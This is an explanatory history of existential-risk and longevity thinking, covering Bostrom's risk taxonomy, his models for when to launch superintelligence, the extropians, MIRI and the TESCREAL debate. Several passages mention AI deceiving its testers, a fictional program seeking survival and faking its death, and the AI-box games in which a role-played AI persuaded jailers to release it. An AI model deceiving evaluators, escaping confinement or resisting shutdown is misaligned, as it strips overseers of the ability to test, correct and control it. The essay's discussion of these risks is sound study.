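In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal car crash is personal and "terminal". A thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Death from old age is a personal, terminal risk like the car crash because, although it kills everyone sooner or later, younger people replace the dead and humanity goes on.

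Bostrom distinguished four kinds of existential disaster:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or an attack.
- **Crunches:** humans survive but can never develop into posthumans.
- **Shrieks:** posthumans come to exist, but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

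Giving up advanced technology forever would be a crunch. By this definition, a permanent ban on superintelligence could be an existential disaster, but a long delay would not be.

He recommended a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can rule out extinction, since an unknown physical process might destroy the Earth tomorrow. The worst possible result of every action is therefore the end of the world, so maximin implies that people should enjoy themselves now as if that end were certain. Maxipok avoids this absurd conclusion by taking probabilities into account.

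Den Otter could not have accepted maxipok, because a future in which he dies and humanity flourishes counts as an okay outcome under that rule. People who care about a better world object instead that it gives no weight to improving a civilisation that survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 20 per cent of what it could. Raising its chance of survival to 85 per cent adds one point of expected value, but doubling what it achieves adds 16. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that such improvements could last. They expect AI-enforced government and early settlement of space to lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power within the coming century, so choices that threaten nobody's survival could still shape the future permanently.

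Bostrom had said from the start that there were other moral goals. A later version, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, limits the rule to people "pursuing the impartial good".

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives would be lost through delay if possible future people count as much as those alive now. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might use each star to power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated people at once. Each century of delay in settling it would lose about that many lives, or 10^29 a second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would be more than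 ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. If humanity has a billion years to use, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who count every possible life, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

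This reasoning works only if it is bad for possible people never to exist. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. Bostrom considered this view at the end of the paper. He wrote that if nobody now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. That would be a great disaster, but comparable to ongoing ones such as poverty and disease. However, he thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to breakthroughs that would let some of today's people live for vastly longer. Those people could lose billions of years of life by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the breakthroughs came, so someone who cares about them has to balance safety against speed.

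A total utilitarian could accept a delay of ten million years for one extra percentage point of safety, but everyone now alive would die before it ended. Bostrom went 23 years without quantifying the trade-off between speed and safety.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) returned to the question from the person-affecting side alone. Bostrom thought building superintelligence was more like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which critics of AI companies had compared it. The patient has to ask whether to have the operation, and whether a better surgeon will become available if they wait.

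His simplest model leaves out waiting. Without superintelligence, people can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumed that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

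(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. On this calculation den Otter should have got into his machine, because a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average.

The figure depends heavily on what superintelligence can do for people alive now. If it gave them only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, argues that even a superintelligence would not cure ageing quickly. The essay points out that AI systems learned to produce art, music and language from billions of examples, but nobody has comparable data on the biology of ageing. A superintelligence could design experiments to collect the data, but it would still have to wait for the results, as More had argued in 1998, and people who are old now might die before then.

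The cut-off also falls if people care less about the distant future. Suppose each year of life counts 3 per cent less than the year before. Then 1,400 years are worth about 33 of today's years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the cut-off drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

### How long to wait

Den Otter's real objection to the machine was that better odds might come along. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best moment to launch comes when another year of deaths would cost as much as another year of research would gain. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the risk falls, that moment arrives when the risk has dropped to

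(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. The formula then puts the launch after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. Another year of research would remove only 1.6 percentage points more. But 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, each losing a 68 per cent chance of living for centuries, a total loss of 1.7 points. The extra year of ordinary life gained by waiting makes up the small difference between that loss and the reduction in risk.

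The starting risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should finally accept. Starting from 90 per cent, they should wait about 20 years and then launch at the same 32 per cent. Long waits make sense only when research reduces the risk at a moderate speed. If research halves the risk every year, four years are enough to bring it from 50 per cent down to about 3. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at once, at 50 per cent.

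Other assumptions change the answer too. Each row of this table starts with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a twentieth a year, and applies Bostrom's method:

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years left without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, but each year counts 3% less than the one before | 15 years | 23% |
| The same 3% discount, but life after the launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
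| No discount, but 200 years left without superintelligence | 37 years | 8% |

Bostrom also accounted for people's reluctance to risk the life they have for a much longer one. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. Including this reluctance lengthened the waits in his model, but not dramatically.

Bostrom thought the timing of a pause would matter more than its length. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers must work on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once they have one, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expected a few weeks or months of very fast progress on safety at that stage, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems ran out. He summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many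 combinations of risk and progress, the best plan was to pause for months or a few years once such a system existed. In some cases it was also best to reach that stage sooner, because each month of research would achieve more there.

In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they improve it. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 80 per cent of the time, so the tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom assumed that a dangerous system would not deceive its testers. If Brown was right that AIs would, a run of passes could encourage people to launch the most dangerous systems early.

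Bostrom was wary of deriving policy from this analysis. A pause might come too early, drive research into secret or military projects, or require a police apparatus that outlasts the danger. If computers kept improving while AI research stood still, progress might be explosive when the pause ended. He preferred that a leading company pause and use its head start to take precautions, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he noted that in early 2026 the leading companies were only a few months apart, which would not allow the pauses of a year or more that his model often favours.

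### Who counts and who decides

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counted Bostrom among the people who had most influenced his views on AI, but the paper appalled him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objected that the paper considers only people alive today, although Bostrom had helped persuade others to care about the far future. He thought this restriction let Bostrom deny responsibility if anyone called the conclusion reckless, by answering that he was merely exploring what one view implies.

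This is partly unfair, because the paper's subtitle includes the words "for Existing People" and Bostrom had discussed the same view in 2003. But the paper's conclusions depend largely on its choice of view. Someone who followed *Astronomical Waste* would never launch at a 32 per cent risk if a few more decades of research could reduce it. Policymakers who remember only the comparison with surgery might not notice that Bostrom had left out future generations.

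Häggström's second objection was that the model measures how long and how well people live but leaves out what they want, and many people care what happens after their death. He thought that if you asked ordinary people what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would not name a figure. Bostrom did consider concern for relatives, and thought it might roughly cancel out, since the young want their grandparents to live and the old want their grandchildren to be safe. That leaves out people who want future generations to exist long after everyone now alive is dead.

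Bostrom noted that his probability of doom could also be read as the share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. The simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to a launch that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse.

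Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only which risks would raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable, and that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology advance. He is right about the model's purpose, and the more elaborate versions usually favour lower risks. But by the same reasoning, a launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to one that is certain to kill about a third of humanity. Average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters if it makes such a launch look worthwhile.

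Häggström also complained that the paper does not address consent. He accepted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. A vote would probably divide people by how long they expected to live. In Bostrom's model, at a starting risk of 50 per cent and the usual rate of progress, someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Old and sick people would probably lose the vote, and many would die before the majority was ready. Bostrom argued that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore wait less. But a failed launch would kill young people, who have more to lose, without their agreement.

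In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. Even a small chance of the endless torment that Yudkowsky had warned Bostrom about would justify a longer wait.

The objection about medicine would have interested den Otter most. Bostrom agreed that an effective treatment for ageing could push the best launch date back considerably. In one of his examples, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, since most people could expect to be alive and the wait would involve no more deaths than ten years at today's rates. But he never estimated how likely such a treatment is. He modelled the progress of safety research in four stages and several scenarios, but for medical progress he considered what would happen if death rates suddenly fell.

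If medicine lowered the pre-launch death rate to the post-launch rate, m₀ would equal m₁ and the formula would give an acceptable risk of zero. Den Otter's 1998 claim therefore follows from Bostrom's basic model. Bostrom's later versions qualify it, because people who no longer aged might still be impatient for the better life that a superintelligence could bring. At a 3 per cent discount rate, that impatience kept most waits in his model fairly short.

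### From the extropians to the longevity movement

The hope of ending ageing is much older than the hope of superintelligence. In *A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who wondered whether people would one day die only from extraordinary accidents or a very slow loss of vitality. The cryonics organisations Alcor, founded in 1972, and the Cryonics Institute, founded in 1976, also came before the extropians.

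Extropians gave the subject a lot of attention. Two weeks after the "longevity vs singularity" thread, the Extropy Institute held its fourth conference, on life extension and genetic engineering, in Berkeley. According to the institute's invitation, *Extro 4* (1999), the speakers included Calvin Harley, chief scientist of the biotechnology company Geron. On the list, members discussed how to win public support. In March 2000 Natasha Vita-More wanted to counter the "deathist" idea that death is natural and good. Zero Powers replied, in a message that Adrian Tymes quoted, that people would support longevity research more readily once they knew the Earth could feed ten billion people who "like to make babies but don't like to die".

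Some members thought the Singularity would solve the problem for them. In July 2001 Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, defended this optimism by pointing to Ray Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating progress. A member who wrote as Reason was not reassured. "Any and all risk associated with my ceasing to exist is unacceptable", he wrote, and he considered relying on a forecast an enormous risk. He granted that futurists might be right that people would talk easily across the world within 20 years, but "aging being defeated soon enough for us not to die" was a much more specific prediction. He thought he could either accept the danger or work to reduce it.

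Reason chose to reduce it. He started a website called the Longevity Meme and later the blog Fight Aging!, which became one of the longevity movement's main sources of news. He shared den Otter's premise, but worried that the Singularity would come too late, not that it would kill him. So he had no need to slow AI down, and could work on ageing without waiting for it.

Max More chose cryonics, and ran Alcor from 2011 to 2020. Reviving a frozen brain would probably require technology far beyond ours, which gives supporters of cryonics a reason to want superintelligence eventually. But cryonics weakens the case for haste, because a frozen patient doesn't age, and a reckless launch would destroy the patients along with everyone else. If everyone who died before the launch were frozen and had a 25 per cent chance of revival afterwards, the best wait in the standard case of Bostrom's model would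 rise from nine years to about 14, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 24 per cent.

Some advocates of brain preservation now make this argument explicitly. They present preservation as a safer alternative to gambling on AI for people who would otherwise die in the next few years. Bostrom has answered that there is a reasonable chance existing methods already work, but that hardly anyone signs up. Cryonics companies have stored only several hundred people in half a century, so cryonics does almost nothing to reduce the overall harm from delay, though it may make a large difference to the people who use it.

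Bruce Klein's Immortality Institute, an online forum founded in 2002, brought several of these approaches together. Its 2004 book, *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, included essays by More, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Aubrey de Grey. Klein turned his attention towards AI, and in 2006 he helped Ben Goertzel organise a workshop on machines with general intelligence.

### De Grey's escape velocity

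De Grey moved in the opposite direction. He had worked in Britain as an AI and software engineer before he taught himself biology in the 1990s. He argued that medicine could treat ageing by repairing the damage often enough, for example by replacing lost cells and clearing out waste the body can't break down, without fully understanding how metabolism causes that damage. He called this approach Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. He and David Gobel set up the Methuselah Foundation, which offered a prize for long-lived mice. In 2009 he and others created a separate SENS Foundation for research.

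De Grey's idea of "longevity escape velocity" was the most important for the argument about delay. A woman of 60 might expect to live another 25 years. If doctors could repair enough damage in 20 years' time to give her 25 more, she would have about 30 years left at 80, and researchers would have that long to develop something better. As long as each treatment arrived before the previous one wore off, she would never have to die of old age, even if nobody had found a complete cure. *The Vitalists Explained* reports that a 2005 talk in which de Grey predicted that people would one day live to 1,000 has had nearly 5 million views.

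Outsiders noticed that de Grey's threshold resembled the Singularity. *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, a 2008 essay on the blog Amor Mundi, discussed a possible "longevity singularity", after which average life expectancy would rise by at least a year every year. The essay also called it foolish to get carried away with talk of imminent immortality. De Grey compared the two ideas himself in a 2009 essay, where he named his threshold the "Methuselarity".

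If de Grey is right, den Otter's condition for waiting is easier to meet than it looks. Medicine would only have to extend people's lives a little, several times in a row, rather than end ageing before a superintelligence arrived. This still depends on the first treatment working, and progress has been slow. Researchers have lengthened the lives of mice, but nobody has yet shown that a treatment reverses ageing in humans or extends their maximum lifespan.

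De Grey's plan did not depend on superintelligence, but he was not hostile to it. He advised the Singularity Institute, whose conferences included talks on longevity. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford described flies bred for long life that were still mating long after ordinary flies had died. Kurzweil tied longevity more closely to AI. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), written with the doctor Terry Grossman, he advised readers to stay alive through diet and supplements until biotechnology improved, and then through biotechnology until nanotechnology and AI could extend their lives further. Readers who follow this plan have a strong reason to want the later stages to arrive quickly.

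### The Vitalists and AI

Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries founded the Vitalists, one of the newer groups, in the early 2020s. The Vitalists want governments and companies to treat defeating death as an urgent priority. Their foundation certifies biotechnology companies that share this aim, and they have helped shape US state laws that make experimental treatments easier to get.

Neither founder appears to have come out of the extropian movement. According to Foresight Institute's *Nathan Cheng*, Cheng gave up a doctorate in physics after "a massive existential crisis", worked in internet marketing, and then started a series of websites about longevity companies and jobs. Gries built and sold consumer technology companies before turning to longevity, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gries*, and he credits de Grey with his interest in the subject. Both men have spoken at Foresight Institute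 events, so they have met the extropians' ideas and institutions without having taken part in the old arguments.

Vitalists also avoid the extropians' vocabulary. Genetic Literacy Project's *Defeating death* (2026) reports that they think "longevity" has become a word for selling supplements with no evidence behind them, while "transhumanism" covers ideas that go well beyond defeating death. Avoiding these words is sensible for people who lobby politicians, and it lets them recruit supporters who want to stay healthy but don't want to become superintelligent.

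Many Vitalists take a view of AI close to Reason's. Ottsjö reports in the longevity newsletter *I am not counting on AI to solve aging* that many of them accept that AI could help but are sceptical of trusting it too much. They want treatments with or without AI, but they are not avoiding the technology. Gries, for example, spoke at a Foresight workshop on AI and biology in 2025.

The strongest claims that AI will soon cure disease come from the people building it. In August 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. Sam Altman has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. A company that wants to move quickly has an interest in such hopes, because it can then describe every day of delay as 170,000 deaths. That doesn't make the hopes false. But much of the help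 might come from specialised systems that design drugs or analyse patients' cells, and a government could allow those while still delaying a superintelligence.

A treatment for ageing would also have to arrive before the decision about superintelligence. Clinical trials commonly take most of a decade, and it can take longer to show that a drug lengthens life. If companies could build a superintelligence by 2030, people would still be ageing at the normal rate when they had to decide whether to launch it. A delay until 2040 would give several treatments time to go through trials. Fewer people would die in the later years of the delay than in the first years, but only if the research succeeded.

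## How far the debates shaped the AI-risk movement

Some of the people who now want to delay superintelligence once wanted to build it as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky helped found an organisation for that purpose in 2000, and it now campaigns for a worldwide halt. He is the most obvious link between the Extropians list and today's AI-risk movement, a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors who think advanced AI could kill everyone. Historians and critics disagree about how much that link explains. People can pass on ideas they didn't invent, and others might have reached the same conclusions independently.

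### From building AI quickly to stopping it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in its 2024 strategy update that the founders assumed greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. They also thought superintelligence was the best charitable cause. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2002 appeal: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" By then Yudkowsky was already worried about an AI's goals, and around 2003 the institute moved most of its research to that problem.

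In the early 2000s much of the discussion moved to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran. The name was short for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on his scale for how strange a future people could contemplate calmly. Members were supposed to be already comfortable with the idea of the Singularity, so they could skip arguments that the extropians kept having. This probably made the discussion more technical, but it also kept out people who might have questioned the premises.

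SL4 members disagreed about whether anyone could safely confine a superintelligence. In 2002 two volunteers who thought they could keep one locked up tested this against Yudkowsky. He played the AI and each volunteer played its jailer in a text conversation that lasted at least two hours. The jailers only had to keep refusing to release him, but both let him out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, and he won only one of three later games played for higher stakes. The games add a little to Vinge's argument about confinement by showing that a human can sometimes persuade a determined jailer, though they can't show how often a superintelligence would succeed.

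Outsiders found the list alarming for other reasons. In a 2007 discussion on the blog of Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, one commenter recalled that an SL4 member had berated himself in 2004 for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous. The commenter was quoting from memory and disliked the institute, but a defender of the institute agreed that the chance of such an accident was close to zero. The defender thought the institute could instead be useful by publishing research that helped future corporate or military projects take safety seriously, which is roughly what happened later.

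From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI focused on building a community of people interested in clear reasoning and existential risk. It then worked on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, and in 2017 it added a programme closer to engineering. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, its leader at the time, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". The public reaction to ChatGPT gave the staff more hope of persuading governments than of solving the problem themselves, and in 2023 they prioritised policy and communications.

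In its current account of its history, MIRI says that its efforts failed to prevent "the current emergency" and calls for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, that of giving a superintelligence goals that are safe for humans. MIRI (2025) planned detailed work for 2026 on how to enforce a halt. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues had already drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

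Yudkowsky and Soares have also come round to an order of technologies similar to the one den Otter and Brown favoured. According to Bourgon's update, they think humans at their present intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They would rather enhance human minds, perhaps by uploading, and let the resulting smarter people work on the problem. One reader objected that uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to den Otter in 1999. He can answer it now only because he also wants a treaty to hold AI back in the meantime, an idea he once considered hopeless.

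### Oxford, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Bostrom brought the subject to Oxford University in 2005 by founding the Future of Humanity Institute, where Anders Sandberg joined him. The institute studied human enhancement as well as catastrophes, but it gradually spent more of its time on AI.

In November 2006 Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about mistakes in reasoning. Yudkowsky was the other main writer, and Bostrom's institute sponsored it. For about two years Yudkowsky posted almost every day on probability, decision-making and morality, and used these subjects to explain why a superintelligence might be dangerous. In 2009 his posts became the core of a new community site, LessWrong. His long Harry Potter story, in which Harry is a scientist, then brought in many readers who had never heard of the extropians.

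Three former list members had created an institute, a blog and a forum that supported each other. The Oxford institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a hub of the movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists later provided much of the money for AI safety. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* puts the investment at more than $300 million since 2015, citing the foundation Open Philanthropy.

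Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger audience. Jan Leike, who later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that long-term worries about AI had entered the mainstream media through Yudkowsky's efforts and, "more importantly", Bostrom's. He thought this had led Elon Musk to give $10 million for research, which went to 37 projects. The dates are consistent with his account, since Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and announced the gift the following January. Leike's account is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two arguments, because he worked in the field and described the connection soon after it happened.

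Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after what its staff called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty. By then many of the people it had trained or persuaded worked elsewhere.

Few of them can have learned the arguments from the list itself. The website holding the archive blocked search engines from indexing it, according to readers' comments under Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. In 2012 Wei Dai, a former list member, put up a copy that they could index. Until then, most newcomers would have met the extropians' arguments only as Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky retold them. Den Otter and Brown had argued just as hard, but they founded nothing and published little, so their arguments had almost no way to spread under their own names.

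### Arguments older than the list

Most of the main arguments existed before 1991. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser's timeline also includes several close matches for positions that list members later defended:

| Year | Earlier version | Similar view on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", robots told to guard people from harm take away their freedom | Yudkowsky's fear of a badly defined duty to preserve humans |
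| 1959 | I. J. Good writes that machines must have "the aim of serving human beings" | Bostrom's plan to build in concern for people |
| 1966 | Cade predicts that nations will race to build thinking machines, ending in one world dictatorship | Bostrom's expectation of a singleton |
| 1977 | In a novel by Thomas J. Ryan, a program seeks survival and resources, then fakes its own death | Den Otter on survival and control, Brown on AIs that fool their testers |
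| 1982 | Good suggests building a superintelligence first and asking it about ethics | Yudkowsky's plan to let a superintelligence find out what is right |

Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled the timeline, so he had a reason to make its founder look original. His evidence is more convincing because it makes the founder look less original, and he said he hoped to reduce "unwarranted hero worship". One reader complained that he had selected only people who believed in the danger and left out the many qualified people who doubted it. Muehlhauser asked for examples of such criticism from before 1993, when his timeline ends, and the reader didn't supply any.

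Organized work on AI risk also began long after the first arguments for it. In 1970, Good proposed that someone start an association to study the consequences of superintelligent machines. The Singularity Institute opened thirty years later, and its founders were then trying to speed up the development of such machines.

Muehlhauser thought the list had still produced many important new ideas, but a timeline that stops in 1993 can't show which ones. The best candidates are probably refinements, such as Bostrom's arguments that a mind would protect its fundamental values and that an AI should interpret its instructions as its creators intended. Good's remark about serving human beings includes neither point. List members arrived at these points because opponents who took superintelligence just as seriously kept attacking their proposals.

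### Direct descent

The novelist Jon Evans makes the strongest claim for the list's influence. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans, 2022) describes a "teenage supergenius" who joined the list in the 1990s, and traces effective altruism, the AI-risk movement, several cults and Bitcoin back to that "odd seed". The chapter is the first in a seven-part series, which Evans later collected with updates in *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023).

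Evans is right that the same people keep turning up, and Max More agrees. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More wrote that most of current transhumanism grew from the extropians, and he named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. But effective altruism had other origins, so it is more accurate to say that it joined with transhumanism than that it grew out of it. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to fight global poverty, drawing on Peter Singer's argument that rich people must help those in extreme need. Many of its supporters became interested in AI later, partly through the Oxford institute and LessWrong.

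Gleiberman makes a more suspicious version of the same claim, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In this account, transhumanists found that open enthusiasm for technology put people off. A 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes advised them to stress safety and fair access instead, and they came to present AI as a danger to manage while still wanting to build it.

Transhumanists did think about their image, but the order of events counts against image as the original reason for the worry about AI. Bostrom argued for building in concern for humans in 1998, four years before Hughes's paper, and he was trying to persuade other transhumanists rather than the public. Yudkowsky's work on friendliness also came before Hughes's paper. The theory also doesn't fit how MIRI's leaders behave now. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in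 a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Few people would give up their retirement savings for public relations, so his worry is probably sincere, though it could still be wrong.

Gleiberman has a better case about the long-term goal. Bourgon wrote that he and his colleagues would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. They want to stop developing it for now so that it goes well later, while someone who opposes a posthuman future altogether might sign the same treaty for a different reason.

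### Longer histories

Historians who begin the story earlier give the list a smaller role. Bell and Taillandier, who used the list's archive, begin in Britain after the First World War. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted science to remake human beings and thought this required the end of capitalism. Bernal imagined people dancing, writing poetry and making love for their first 60 to 120 years, after which surgeons would begin to mechanise them. Bell and Taillandier trace a shift over the following decades from socialism to liberalism, from Britain to the United States, and from biology towards computing and AI.

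Some writers call transhumanism an "ideological constellation" because its members share some themes but combine them with very different politics. Max More wanted markets to replace the state, while Nick Bostrom wanted governments to coordinate against existential risks. One shared theme they identify is a belief that a scientific or economic elite should find the way forward for everyone else. Den Otter's claim that only a handful of people grasped what was coming is a good example.

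Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, separates three ideas of how the posthuman future would come about, based on individuals' unlimited freedom to change themselves, the market's ability to use scattered knowledge, and the sum of everyone's interests over the long term. These match the disagreements on the list fairly well. Den Otter relied mostly on the first, Hanson on the second and the later Bostrom on the third. "The extropians" is therefore too broad a label for those who shaped the AI-risk movement. The calculation of future lives in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* had a large influence on the movement, but den Otter's determination to save himself had very little.

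Thomas Moynihan goes back further, arguing in *X-Risk* (2020) that for most of history people could hardly conceive of human extinction as we do. They expected a divine judgement that would give history a meaning, or assumed that nature would eventually replace whatever it lost. Thinkers only began to accept in the eighteenth century that intelligence could disappear for good and leave a universe where nothing mattered to anyone. On this account, Bostrom named and organised a worry that was already more than two centuries old. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has also written a history of the idea, gives Bostrom a larger role. In an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres said that earlier writers had mentioned the loss of future progress, but that Bostrom's definition of existential risk made lost potential the main point.

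### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is close to Extropianism but puts more emphasis on spreading through space, and rationalism means the community around LessWrong. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the 2024 paper's argument that companies are trying to build human-level AI largely because of values that come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this account, the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive among the builders, whose talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps them avoid accountability.

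Torres told Sirius that two things drive the race, profit and TESCREALism, and cited DeepMind as evidence of TESCREALism's influence. Demis Hassabis had attended transhumanist conferences, and Shane Legg had spoken at the Singularity Summit. These contacts helped DeepMind's founders find money. But computer scientists have wanted to build machines with general intelligence since the 1950s, when early researchers set out to simulate every feature of human intelligence. To show that the ideology made a difference, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that DeepMind's founders would have done something else without it.

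The connection with eugenics is clearest at the beginning. Haldane and Bernal both wanted to combine eugenics with genetic engineering, although Haldane also attacked mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify class and racial inequality. By the 1990s, the extropians' arguments about AI were mostly about software and uploading, and selective breeding had no part in them. Attitudes from eugenics may have persisted without the theory, but showing that they did would require evidence at each stage.

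The fullest reply, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on elections and free speech without noticing it. It would be a mistake to infer from this that the two parties have a single programme, and Brennan thinks Torres makes the same kind of mistake by treating everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

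Torres's answer, quoted on the DAIR page, is that supporters and opponents of faster AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. This is largely true of Yudkowsky and Andreessen. But people who want the same future can still disagree about whether the next step in AI development will kill everyone, and governments have to decide whether to allow that step.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Torres agreed with Sirius that transhumanists vary widely, that some oppose libertarianism, and that the label is meant to "gesture at the worst aspects". According to a summary of the paper by Globaia, not everyone linked to these movements believes all the views described, and many AI researchers don't know of any connection.

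Torres also criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on AI projects, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replied that Torres wants a moratorium on AI too, and that nobody could enforce one without some threat of force. Brennan's reply is overstated, since sanctions or control over the supply of chips might be enough in many cases. But they would not be enough against a determined nuclear power with its own chip factories, the case Yudkowsky worries about most.

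### Bostrom's email

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was a student. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked the sentence, and used a racial slur. He had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, so he released the email himself. He called the email disgusting and said it had never represented his views. Many readers thought the apology made things worse, because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups and left the question to others. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

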